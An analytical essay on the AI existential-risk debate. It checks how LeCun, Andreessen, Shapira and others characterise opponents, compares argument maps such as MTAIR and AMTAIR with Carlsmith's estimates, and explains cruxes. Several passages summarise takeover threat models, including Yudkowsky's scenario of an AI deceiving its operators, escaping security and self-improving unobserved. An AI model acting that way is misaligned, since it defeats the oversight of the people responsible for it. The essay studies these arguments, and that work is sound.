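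4. Compare their scope. LeCun told an audience at the VivaTech conference that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. Anyone who quotes him as saying that human-level AI is impossible has dropped the words about language models.
5. Compare their dates. Schmidt's 2016 remark about turning the computers off may be a poor guide to what he thought in 2023.
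6. Mark the attribution accurate, distorted or unverifiable. If it is distorted, say whether strength, scope or date is at fault.

"Unverifiable" means that the analyst found no statement close enough to compare. It shouldn't become a polite word for "false".

A transcript alone is rarely enough to show that a speaker has misrepresented someone's position. As Aikin and Casey point out, a straw man works because the audience doesn't know it is a misrepresentation, and the only way to detect one is to know the target's actual position. When the target has just spoken, as Philo had, that position is in the previous turn. But LeCun and Andreessen each described the people who fear AI in interviews with Fridman, where none of those people was present to object.

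Even when the target of a straw man is present, her failure to object is weak evidence that she holds the view attributed to her. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, considers people who fall for straw men of their own views, and notes that linguistic accounts of the fallacy can allow for them, although theorists often assume that a straw man can fool only the audience because the target knows what she meant. Fooling the target seems quite likely in a live debate. If a speaker says that a catastrophe is possible and her opponent responds as if she had said it is probable, she may start defending the stronger claim without noticing.

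### What "doomers assume" could mean

Claims about what a whole camp believes are the hardest to check. "Doomers" have no membership list or agreed doctrine, and a speaker who says "doomers assume X" could mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What would test it |
|---|---|
| All of them believe it | One member who doesn't |
| Some of them believe it | One member who does |
| Most of them believe it | A survey |
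| Their argument needs it | Removing the premise to see whether the argument still works |

People easily confuse the last meaning with the others. Someone can believe an AI takeover would be sudden and make an argument that still works if the takeover is slow.

Even estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary too much for a simple generalisation. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, puts it at about 50 per cent. Bengio says that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him, according to episode notes by the podcast host Robert Wiblin. "Doomers think catastrophe is likely" therefore describes Shapira reasonably well but misses Bengio's reason for concern, which would still apply even if the chance were very low.

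An unnamed opponent may still be real. American presidents traditionally don't name their real opponents in the State of the Union address, and a podcast guest may just not want to single anyone out.

### LeCun on the single event

The supplement to the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues records LeCun as saying that AI doomers assume superintelligence will arrive as a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Language models summarised the interview and then extracted this premise, so the wording may be harsher or milder than his. The check below applies to the claim as worded in the supplement.

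In the same supplement, Yudkowsky, who was on the podcast before LeCun, comes closest to holding the attributed position. His reconstructed argument has a "critical moment", when a system becomes able to deceive its operators or get past their security. The system then reaches a computing cluster with weaker controls and improves itself unobserved until it is smart enough to kill everyone. His argument shares the single machine and the decisive moment with the attributed position, but the self-improvement could take some time, and the system becomes superintelligent at the end of it, after the escape.

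Shapira also holds this view only in part. In 2024 he said that he expected a superintelligent AI to produce the next century's theoretical physics the moment someone turned it on, and that intelligence could rise far above the human level within one mind. He also said that his case for doom doesn't require any particular speed, because an increase over years or even decades would be fast enough unless people managed to align the AI or raise their own intelligence to match. So he expects something close to what LeCun describes, but his argument doesn't assume it. In June 2026 Shapira defended three claims, none of which requires a single machine: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first superintelligences, and that the resulting equilibrium would be lethal even with an aligned one.

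Yampolskiy clearly does not hold this position, at least in the argument the supplement attributes to him. He says that AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves and will interact with malevolent people, and that a guarantee of safety would have to last a hundred years or more. On this argument, slow progress wouldn't help much, because it would leave more time for something to go wrong. His interview came 15 episodes after LeCun's, so LeCun wasn't responding to it.

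LeCun's claim is therefore roughly accurate about some people who fear AI, but too broad if he meant all of them. If he was describing what the case for existential risk requires, he was wrong about both Yampolskiy and Shapira.

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy that Koçak and colleagues generated with language models needs the same care. It lists seven divergences and traces four of them to a conflict between LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually and Yampolskiy's forecast that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. But one person could hold both forecasts, since "keep improving" describes a gradual process, if anything. The two men probably do disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace. An analyst who has already accepted LeCun's description of doomers could easily mistake this for a disagreement about whether superintelligence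 will arrive suddenly.

### Andreessen on the contradiction

According to the supplement, Andreessen claims that arguments for existential risk are self-contradictory because they depend on AI systems being both capable enough to destroy the world and so limited that code bugs or blind rule-following would make them go wrong.

Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with Yudkowsky's, but Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario can analyse software, find security flaws, hide its escape and leave a decoy behind. The bugs in the story are in the computers that are supposed to contain the AI.

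Yampolskiy comes closer, since his argument about bugs involves a system that is both very powerful and faulty. This isn't a contradiction either, because a fault can make a system dangerous without making it weak. For example, a bug in a bank's software can send a million payments to the wrong accounts at full speed.

The nearest case to blind rule-following is the paperclip maximizer, which is brilliant at finding means but never reconsiders a silly goal. Andreessen could argue that no system that stupid about goals could be that clever about everything else, and Mitchell made a similar point about common sense at the Munk debate. This is a serious objection. But people who take the paperclip story seriously would reject that inference, because they think a system could understand what people want and not care. So Andreessen is inferring the limitation from their view.

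Andreessen could fairly have argued that the machine his opponents describe would have to be stupid, but saying that they imagine a stupid machine distorts their position. Someone may hold the view as Andreessen states it, so the analyst can't confidently call it a hollow man, but Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy don't.

Koçak and colleagues classify both LeCun's and Andreessen's claims about doomers as factual premises, and they don't assess whether premises are true. Their language models then list Andreessen's charge of contradiction as one of two root disagreements between him and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky describes a coherent way for an AI to escape. The models were given Yudkowsky's argument, but their task was to find incompatible claims, and a charge of contradiction is incompatible with a coherent account. They had no separate label for a critic who misdescribes the argument he is criticizing.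 Anyone who uses such a list to explain why two people disagree should first identify the premises about what other people think and check them separately.

### A claim about LeCun

People concerned about AI risk also make claims about sceptics. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* introduces LeCun as the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who does not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. Its author listened to the interview to understand him better and found him thoughtful, so the source isn't hostile to him.

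Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* opens with LeCun describing the concentration of power through proprietary AI systems as a much bigger danger than everything else. According to the argument in the supplement, some AI systems may go rogue, but good ones could be used against them. Before the Munk debate, he called language models "intrinsically unsafe". He therefore acknowledges several risks, although the danger from proprietary systems is mainly about who controls AI, and he expects people to replace language models with something safer.

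LeCun has also called the existential risk negligible. The description is therefore accurate if "the risks" means existential risk, but too broad if it means risks in general. The author contrasts LeCun with the view of AI safety associated with the online forum LessWrong, where the fear of extinction is prominent. This context favours the narrower meaning, but someone who reads the sentence on its own could easily think it refers to risks in general.

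Saying that someone "does not acknowledge" a risk also suggests that the risk exists and he won't admit it. LeCun would reject that implication. "Does not believe in" would describe his position without taking a side.

### Misjudging other people's forecasts

These cases show that misattribution happens, but we can't tell from them how common it is because they aren't a random sample. Forecasts are easier to study, since a researcher can compare what people think others predicted with the actual predictions.

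*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, estimated the chances of various threats to humanity and explained their reasons. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

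Participants who were strongly convinced of the risk from AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This error is the opposite of caricaturing sceptics as complacent, but it could still produce misattributions. An advocate who thinks that most informed people privately share her estimate may take an honest "well below 1 per cent" for evasion or bravado.

The strong proponents' own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts were not. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when they have less risk of soon being proved wrong. That might also explain the misjudgements. Other possible explanations are that people commonly assume others think as they do, and that someone who spends most of her time with colleagues who fear AI may overestimate how common the fear is.

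The result concerns probability estimates, and someone could guess an opponent's estimate correctly while getting the reasons for it completely wrong. It also doesn't show that people who fear AI are worse than sceptics at describing the other side's arguments.

### Shapira's account of Hanson

In 2024 Shapira debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who puts the chance of doom below 1 per cent. Shapira then reviewed the two-hour recording and published Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), with excerpts from what he considered the most substantive 30 per cent. He says that having time to think gave him better arguments than he made during the debate. This avoids the iron man, because he doesn't claim to have made those arguments at the time.

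Hanson didn't get the same chance to respond again, and none of the comments under the debate announcement is recognisably his. So his positions have to be checked against the excerpts, which Shapira selected, and earlier interviews.

| What Shapira attributes to Hanson | What Hanson said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He gets below 1 per cent by multiplying independent assumptions | Each element is "kind of unlikely", and together they are "pretty unlikely" | Accurate |
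| People should wait for concrete systems before dealing with most of the problems | He sees no better solution than to wait and then look for things going wrong | Accurate |
| Apes only needed to copy each other better to get economic growth like ours | Culture includes working out which things are worth copying | Distorted in strength |
| Perhaps three-quarters of the human brain is for "clever analysis" of social situations | Two tentative remarks about different questions | Distorted by combining them |
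| He would say that an imperfect training method can be improved as needed | Nothing close | Unverifiable |

Hanson's argument about probability has seven parts: a weak AI system rapidly becomes very strong, nobody monitors and stops it, its abilities are broad, it acts on goals of its own, it doesn't obey its creators, its values have changed from theirs, and no other AI notices and opposes it. Shapira illustrates this by giving each part a 50 per cent chance. If the parts are independent, the probability of all seven happening is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is Shapira's own, but it represents Hanson's reasoning fairly.

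Shapira objected that the parts aren't independent. For example, a system that has become enormously more capable has probably already got past its monitors. If the first part has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and each of the other six has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27 per cent. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to say what underlying event makes the parts happen together. They disagree about how the parts are connected, and Shapira showed this without distorting Hanson's view.

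Shapira's report of Hanson's view on waiting also matches what Hanson said in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more later and the resources had other uses. But Shapira adds that Hanson is hoping there will be no rapid increase in intelligence, and a reader might conclude from this that Hanson expects slow change. By Shapira's own account, Hanson's main scenario has the world economy's doubling time falling from 15 years to two months. Shapira's closing list of cruxes makes clear that Hanson expects this acceleration to spread across the world economy and doubts that it would start inside one machine.

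The passage about apes is less fair. Hanson did say that apes could have done science if they had had culture. But he also said that a brain needs several particular features to support culture, and his definition of culture includes figuring out what is relevant to copy. Shapira asks whether an ape that was very good at copying physicists could invent the theory of relativity. The question is effective against someone who thinks copying is enough, but Hanson had said that more was needed.

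Shapira got the figure of three-quarters by combining two of Hanson's answers into a view about what most of the brain is for. Hanson first said it wasn't clear that a brain a quarter of the size couldn't have supported culture. Later, when Shapira asked why the brain had kept growing, Hanson mentioned the hypothesis that complicated social life rewarded cleverness, said it didn't seem "terribly wrong", and added that brains are useful in many ways. Shapira included the word "potentially", but Hanson had not connected the two remarks.

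In the last row of the table, Shapira imagines what Hanson would have said if pressed about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Shapira labels this as a guess. Hanson actually said that companies will readily admit to future problems because denying them would be bad publicity.

Participants corrected some attributions immediately. Hanson asked whether Shapira's main point was that people might get bad advice from AI advisers. Shapira called this a poor description because it suggested that a human would slowly consider the advice. Hanson then suggested that humans would authorise bad projects on an AI's recommendation. Shapira agreed, but said that authorising them would amount to pressing the enter key. Because Hanson had put his description as a question, correcting it took only a few turns.

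Shapira did the same when he suggested that Hanson's method would usually be right but would miss a huge disruption, and asked Hanson whether that description was correct. Hanson disagreed, answering that people could have seen past accelerations as they began and that he expected the same of future ones. An analyst should record the blind spot as Shapira's objection, not as a concession by Hanson, even though Hanson had said a moment earlier that he was happy to admit to a lot of uncertainty.

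Shapira had read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and practised stating Hanson's position as Hanson would, but some of Hanson's answers still surprised him. Near the end, Hanson said that he still wasn't very clear about the scenario Shapira feared, and that it wasn't the one he had expected. He suggested that Shapira describe it in a short essay, and said that such conversations go better when each side can read a concise summary of the other's view. An analyst could also check the attributed positions against such summaries.

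## Maps of the whole AI risk debate

Each summary Hanson asked for would set out one person's view. Some researchers have tried to put the whole AI risk debate on a single map. They collect claims from papers, blog posts and conversations, merge similar ones, and link each claim to the others it bears on.

A map of the whole debate may have one box for the question of whether AI systems will improve themselves, even if thirty people have argued about it. The map shows what the answer would affect, such as the speed of progress and the chance of a catastrophe. Unlike a reconstruction of one exchange, it usually doesn't show who raised the question, who replied, or whether the reply missed the point.

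Early maps recorded more of the exchange between participants. In 1998 the political scientist Robert Horn published seven poster-sized maps of the debate about whether computers can think. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 argument that machines could think, and they link more than 800 claims and rebuttals. Each box shows who made the claim, and each link shows whether one claim supports or disputes another, so a reader can follow an objection to its answer.

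Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram covers key hypotheses in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its boxes contain the hypotheses but not the names of the people who argued about them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a much larger map that builds on this diagram.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, usually known as MTAIR, and Cottier was on the team. They published a first version in 2021 as a series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and the summary report a year later. The map has six main parts. Its central term is high-level machine intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant mental work that people do.

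| Part of the map | What people dispute there |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What human evolution and other comparisons suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead to it, and how soon |
| Takeoff | Whether progress will then be sudden or gradual, and whether AI systems will improve themselves |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training will produce systems that pursue objectives of their own, called mesa-optimizers |
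| Safety research | Which research could make the systems safer |
| Failure modes | How a takeover or a gradual loss of control could happen |

Most boxes, or nodes, stand for a hypothesis or a quantity. Others are modules, which contain smaller maps. Small squares mark places where several conditions must all hold, or where any one of them is enough.

An arrow from A to B means that information about A would change one's estimate of B. A doesn't have to cause B, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but doesn't cause it. Unlike the support and attack links in an ordinary argument map, the arrows don't show whether A makes B more or less likely. That depends on the numbers someone later attaches to them.

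Different team members built different parts of the map, mainly from a literature review and their own understanding of the debates, and outside researchers commented on drafts. The team also treated readers' responses to the posts as a form of expert input. The map is therefore useful as a record of what a small group thought the debate was about after reading a lot of it, but it isn't a survey of what people on each side believe.

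### One path to catastrophe

The team's own example of how disputes connect starts with whether high-level machine intelligence will be an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals of its own accord. With a few steps added from the rest of the map, the path goes like this:

1. The AI may be an agent, or it may be more like a collection of services with no overall goal.
2. If it is an agent, it is more likely to try to modify itself or to design a successor.
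3. If such changes are technically feasible, a very fast takeoff becomes more likely.
4. A very fast takeoff makes it easier for one AI, or a coalition of them, to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.
5. If that AI is also misaligned, the result could be an existential catastrophe. People might prevent this by aligning the AI before it becomes powerful, or by building it so that they can correct it along the way.

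Hanson and Shapira disagree about step 3 because Hanson doubts that a rapid acceleration would start inside one machine. LeCun also disputes step 3, but most of his argument concerns step 5, since he expects engineers to correct AI systems as they go.

Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on this path. The map has another outcome, loss of control, for failures that develop gradually and unnoticed, without any AI seizing power over the rest. Proof that takeoff will be slow would rule out the first route to catastrophe but not the second. Perhaps the map's clearest advantage over a transcript is showing at a glance that the case for existential risk doesn't depend on the single sudden event LeCun described.

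A map with probabilities can also show how much a disagreement matters. In an invented example, a fast takeoff has a 50 per cent chance if AI systems can improve themselves and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. A catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance after a fast takeoff and a 10 per cent chance after a slow one. Someone who gives self-improvement a 20 per cent chance then gets an 11.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and someone who gives it an 80 per cent chance gets 14.2 per cent. In this example, their strong disagreement about self-improvement changes the chance of catastrophe by only 2.4 percentage points.

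### What the project left unfinished

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing decision models and calculating with them. They planned for experts to supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The program would then run many random simulations to estimate, for example, the chance of a given catastrophe or how much a particular safety strategy would help.

In 2021 this was mostly a plan. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that can take probabilities, but collecting the estimates was a separate problem. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team asked readers what would be useful and how to proceed. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* calls the failure modes the model's principal outputs, so without those estimates the map could show how a catastrophe might depend on other questions, but not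 how likely it was.

### Disagreement as a second layer of uncertainty

In 2023 members of the project published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which quantified a much smaller model. They took the model's structure from Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall risk.

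Users can move a slider for each premise and see the result. They can also load the estimates of AI safety researchers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's estimates imply a 9.15 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, but the reviewers vary widely, and two experts may give probabilities of 15 and 80 per cent for the same question.

An average hides this variation. It is 10 per cent whether ten experts all say 10 or five say 1 and five say 19. The model therefore represents both an expert's probability that a catastrophe will happen and how that probability varies from one expert to another. For each premise, the program treats the reviewers' answers as a sample of wider expert opinion and fits a curve to them. On the resulting curve for the overall risk of catastrophe, about 10 per cent of experts would put the risk above 17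 per cent, and about 5 per cent would put it above 27.

These percentages come from a fitted curve, not a count of experts. Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to write the reviews, so the spread is weak evidence about the views of people like LeCun and Mitchell. A wide spread also doesn't show why the reviewers' answers differed. Two reviewers may have read "strategically aware" differently, or they may have meant the same thing and disagreed about the future.

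The model shows no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. That is probably a deeper disagreement than one between estimates of 5 and 15 per cent, but the fitted curve cannot represent it.

Some sceptics find no particular flaw in Carlsmith's premises but distrust any long, abstract chain of reasoning. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests that this may help explain why superforecasters and AI safety researchers still disagreed after months of discussion. The model lets users express this distrust by giving more weight to "outside views", which compare AI with other cases instead of following the steps of his argument. One such view compares humanity's position with that of a species that meets a more powerful one. Participants in a later discussion of the model wanted outside views to have more weight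 than they did in its default settings.

As evidence that a shared model can help opponents, the article describes a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After decades of deadlock, a model of the options helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because those organisations were deciding about platforms that already existed, while people in the AI debate can't agree on what kind of system they are discussing.

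### AMTAIR: from a text to a network

Making such maps by hand takes a long time. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to make them. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates that each formal model in the earlier project took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, and adds that the models were hard to update.

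AMTAIR works in two stages. In the first, a language model turns a text into an outline in ArgDown, a notation that normally marks supporting claims with a plus sign and opposing claims with a minus sign. In Meyer's version, an indented line is instead a cause of the line above it. In the second stage, the program lists the probabilities the outline needs and sends the whole list and the outline to a language model, which fills in the probabilities. The program then turns the outline with probabilities, which Meyer calls BayesDown, into a Bayesian network.

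A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of states of its direct causes, or "parents". The probability that all the nodes are in some particular combination of states is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Meyer tests the system on a textbook example with rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The chance of rain is 20 per cent. The sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't, so the overall chance that it is running is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 32.2 per cent. The results in *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system, list 32.2 per cent as the chance of wet grass and 44.8 per cent as the chance that the sprinkler is running. The two figures seem to be swapped. This mistake is easy to make and correct, but Meyer offers the example as evidence that the probabilities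 are coherent.

A more serious problem appears in Meyer's example of the outlining stage, a short passage about AI. According to the passage, artificial general intelligence will probably lead to rapid self-improvement, which could produce systems that seek power, and "without solved alignment" this would threaten humanity's existence. The outline has nodes for general intelligence, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk, but none for alignment. An optimist who expects researchers to solve alignment could agree with everything in the passage but would have nowhere in the outline to state their disagreement about alignment.

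The change in what the plus and minus signs mean also loses the difference between support and opposition, because the published program uses both signs only to measure how far a line is indented. The probabilities can restore that difference if the language model gets them right.

### How well Meyer tested it

Meyer leaves comprehensive benchmarking to future work, and parts of the results section describe what an assessment "would likely reveal". The main evidence is a comparison of how two people, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, extracted the argument of a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen about how current AI could contribute to existential risk.

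Meyer reports that the two agreed almost perfectly on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. This seems plausible, since careful readers of the paper's claim that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare can agree that AI affects cyber warfare and still have no good way to choose between 40 and 70 per cent.

Their independence is harder to judge. Both have the author's surname, which is common in German, and he thanks them in *Preface* without saying whether they are related to him. He wanted their help because he worried that he had built his own intuitions into the system. People who know him well may share some of those intuitions, so strangers would have been a better check.

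*Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix, prints two outlines with 15 nodes each. Their wording is identical except for quotation marks and one entry, where "corporation" has become "cooperation". Two people working separately are very unlikely to have produced them, given that Boltužić and Šnajder's annotators shared only about a third of their words. According to the appendix, one annotator also called a node "Corporate_Power", a name that occurs in neither outline. Meyer may have printed two copies of one person's work by mistake. Either way, a reader can't use the outlines to confirm that the annotators agreed, and Meyer gives no kappa or other measure of agreement.

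He also doesn't compare the system's output for this paper with the annotators'. He does say that the system took less than two minutes, while each annotator took four to six hours.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's report is a better check, because he stated his premises and numbers himself. He asks what will happen by 2070 with AI systems that are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Meyer gives two versions of the argument in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, one in the main text and one in the footnotes. The wording below is shortened, and the numbers are percentages.

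| | Carlsmith's report | Meyer's main text | Meyer's footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APS systems become feasible to build: 65 | Transformative AI arrives this century: 80 | APS systems exist by 2070: 65 |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them: 80 | AI systems pursue objectives in the world: 95 | Aligned systems are harder to build: 40 |
| 3 | Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do: 40 | Systems have incentives to seek power: 40 | People deploy misaligned systems anyway: 70 |
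| 4 | Deployed systems seek power with serious effects: 65 | Systems are capable enough to threaten humanity: 65 | Misaligned systems seek power: 65 |
| 5 | This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 | Systems are misaligned despite safety efforts: 50 | This permanently disempowers humanity: 40 |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 | Misaligned power-seeking ends in catastrophe: 65 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 |
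| Product | 5.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

Meyer gives the total as about 5 per cent both times. That is right for Carlsmith's numbers but not for either of Meyer's lists.

The main text has five of Carlsmith's six numbers, mostly attached to other claims. The sixth is 50, where Carlsmith has a second 40. Changing it to 40 would bring the product back to 5.1 per cent. The footnotes are closer to the original, but they leave out the premise about incentives and add one about deployment. The added premise resembles a step in the 2023 model, an openly modified version of Carlsmith's argument. Meyer credits his list to the MTAIR report of 2022 and notes that Carlsmith's estimates vary slightly between versions of his paper. But that variation can't explain why the numbers in the list don't multiply to the stated total.

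The extracted network contains another error. It puts the chance of human disempowerment at 20.8 per cent and the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95 per cent. Multiplying these gives almost 20 per cent, but the network lists the chance of catastrophe as 5 per cent. Carlsmith's first three estimates multiply to exactly 20.8 per cent, so that figure was probably a running total from halfway through his argument. The network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the program generated more than 100 questions about probabilities for it. Carlsmith's six estimates don't cover all of these, so the language model had to infer many of the numbers.

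These errors matter once someone uses the model. Meyer estimates that compulsory safety certification could cut the chance that people deploy misaligned systems from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, and the overall risk from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. He attributes the 70 per cent figure to Carlsmith's original model, but it isn't one of Carlsmith's six estimates.

A conclusion can thus stay the same while its premises change. A reader who recognises "about 5 per cent" as Carlsmith's figure has no obvious reason to doubt the rest, and might criticise him for being 80 per cent sure of transformative AI this century. Carlsmith would then have to answer for a claim he didn't make in that form, although nobody meant to caricature him. Even the 5 per cent is out of date, because by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

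Meyer's account of MTAIR has a similar problem. Meyer says the team translated influential arguments into separate Bayesian networks, each representing one worldview, but the team described its 2021 map as one model that pooled hypotheses from many debates. Meyer's description fits the 2023 model better. Anyone working from a second-hand reconstruction should multiply the numbers and check the original, which takes a few minutes in Carlsmith's case.

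### Objections and replies

One objection is that a map imposes its makers' framework on everyone else. The team chose the questions, and anyone who thinks those are the wrong questions can only refuse to answer, as some of Carlsmith's reviewers did. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a map has trouble representing views that involve feedback, such as the claim that fear of a rival's AI leads developers to speed up work on their own, which in turn frightens the rival.

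The MTAIR team expected disagreement about the links as well as the boxes, and asked readers to point out views that the map failed to capture. Meyer replies in *Discussion* that if different tools find similar structures in a text, the result is robust, and that if they don't, the text was probably ambiguous. But one of the tools may be wrong, and two tools built on similar language models could agree because they make the same mistake. On loops, he argues that a simple model with visible gaps is better than a mental model with hidden ones. That is fair if readers know what the model leaves out, but the four-node outline doesn't show that alignment is missing.

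Another objection is that the numbers are falsely precise, and Vermeer would probably agree. Meyer answers that his system can use ranges, that every probability depends on stated assumptions, and that the exact value often doesn't affect a decision. He also argues that anyone who calls something "highly likely" is already reasoning with probabilities. These are good reasons to ask people for numbers, but weaker reasons to supply numbers on their behalf. A speaker at the Munk debate, evidently Mitchell, gave no figure, so entering 2 per cent for her in a network would attribute to her a view she had declined to state. The excerpts Meyer prints from Carlsmith's network use single values rather than ranges.

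These maps have no way to show misunderstandings, which is their biggest drawback for finding where people talk past each other. Each hypothesis appears in only one wording, which hides the possibility that two speakers mean different things by it. Andreessen's charge that his opponents contradict themselves is hard to place because it is a claim about what they believe, while the boxes contain claims about AI. If the map-maker leaves it out, readers won't learn that Andreessen misdescribed Yudkowsky. If the map-maker turns it into a doubt about whether a powerful AI could have silly goals, Andreessen's objection will seem better than it was.

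The projects have a partial reply. The MTAIR team asked readers to report explanations that seemed confused, so that it wouldn't record a confusion as a disagreement. Meyer writes that disagreements in the earlier project sometimes "evaporated" once people had to specify a range of probabilities, though he doesn't give an example. Both methods require the people involved to explain what they meant, which is rarely possible when working from a recording.

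An analyst can still use a map alongside a transcript by finding the box on the map where each speaker's turn belongs. Mitchell's remark that superhuman AI is not coming in the foreseeable future belongs with the paths to high-level machine intelligence, while the Munk motion belongs with the failure modes. The map connects the two, so her remark bears on the motion if the motion is about the near future. The analyst has to go back to the recording to find out whether she understood the motion that way.

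## Cruxes: the claims on which a disagreement depends

Mitchell's doubts about timing were a crux for her if she would have voted for the Munk motion without them. A map can show that these doubts bear on the motion, but not whether her vote depended on them.

Many premises are not cruxes. Someone with two independent arguments for a conclusion can give up a premise of one argument and still accept the conclusion because of the other.

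A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Suppose Ben would start to worry about extinction if he became convinced that future AI systems will be able to plan, and Ana would stop worrying if she became convinced that they never will. Then "future AI systems will be able to plan" is a double crux, and whichever of them is wrong about it has a reason to change sides. But if Ana mainly fears that people will use AI to make a pathogen, the claim is a crux only for Ben, because she would still worry even if she became convinced that AI systems will never be able to plan.

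### The double crux procedure

CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches people to look for double cruxes when they disagree about something important. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The two people state their disagreement precisely enough to know what would count as evidence.
2. Each looks for claims that would change their own mind if they turned out to be wrong about them.
3. They compare the results and look for a claim that one of them believes, the other denies, and both positions depend on.
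4. If they can't check that claim directly, they look for something they can check that would be evidence about it.
5. They discuss the new claim instead of the original one, and repeat the process if they get stuck.

The second step differs most from ordinary debate because each person looks for weak points in their own position. It also makes people less likely to keep attributing the wrong position to each other, since nobody has to guess what the other person's view depends on.

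There is little evidence about how well this works. When CFAR explained the technique publicly, it said the core concept was fairly settled but the execution was still in flux, and called its explanation "more of a folk recipe". Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, lists its epistemic status as "Preliminary/tentative". The case for the technique rests mostly on the experience of people who use it. A reader of Sabien's earlier essay, also called *Double crux*, suspected that the crux itself might not contribute much, and that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. To test this, someone would have to compare pairs who look for cruxes with pairs who are only told to understand each other.

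The method may also fail when people disagree about what counts as evidence. They could trace one crux after another back to that question and then have no agreed way to answer it.

### Cruxes that people name, infer or measure

An analyst can learn about a crux in different ways, and they are not equally reliable.

A speaker may name the crux. In interviews after a study of AI risk forecasts, two sceptics said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI systems could learn from sensory data much as people do. Such statements are good evidence of what speakers think would change their minds, though they can be wrong about that.

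If the speaker doesn't name a crux, the analyst may infer one from a transcript, as Byrnes did for LeCun and Mitchell, but then has to guess whether the speaker has other reasons for the same conclusion. The root divergences that Koçak and colleagues extracted from podcasts have the same weakness, because two speakers' premises can conflict even if neither speaker would change their conclusion after giving up their own premise. It is best to check an inferred crux with the speaker.

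Researchers can also measure a crux if people are willing to give probabilities. They ask each person how likely a claim is, and how likely the catastrophe is if the claim is true. The answers show how much the claim matters to that person, even if it would only partly change their view. This method uses the person's own estimates of how much claims affect an outcome, whereas a crux map shows only how they could affect it.

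### How a crux changes the gap between two people

Let X be an existential catastrophe and C a possible crux, such as "AI systems will learn to copy themselves and avoid being shut down by 2030". A person whose probabilities are consistent must satisfy

P(X) = P(C)P(X|C) + P(not C)P(X|not C)

Here P(X|C) is the probability of a catastrophe if C is true. In an invented example, a concerned person and a sceptic give these answers:

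| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| P(X\|C) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| P(X\|not C) | 0.10 | 0.001 | about 0.10 |
| P(X) | 0.20 | about 0.003 | about 0.20 |

The concerned person's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The sceptic's is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029.

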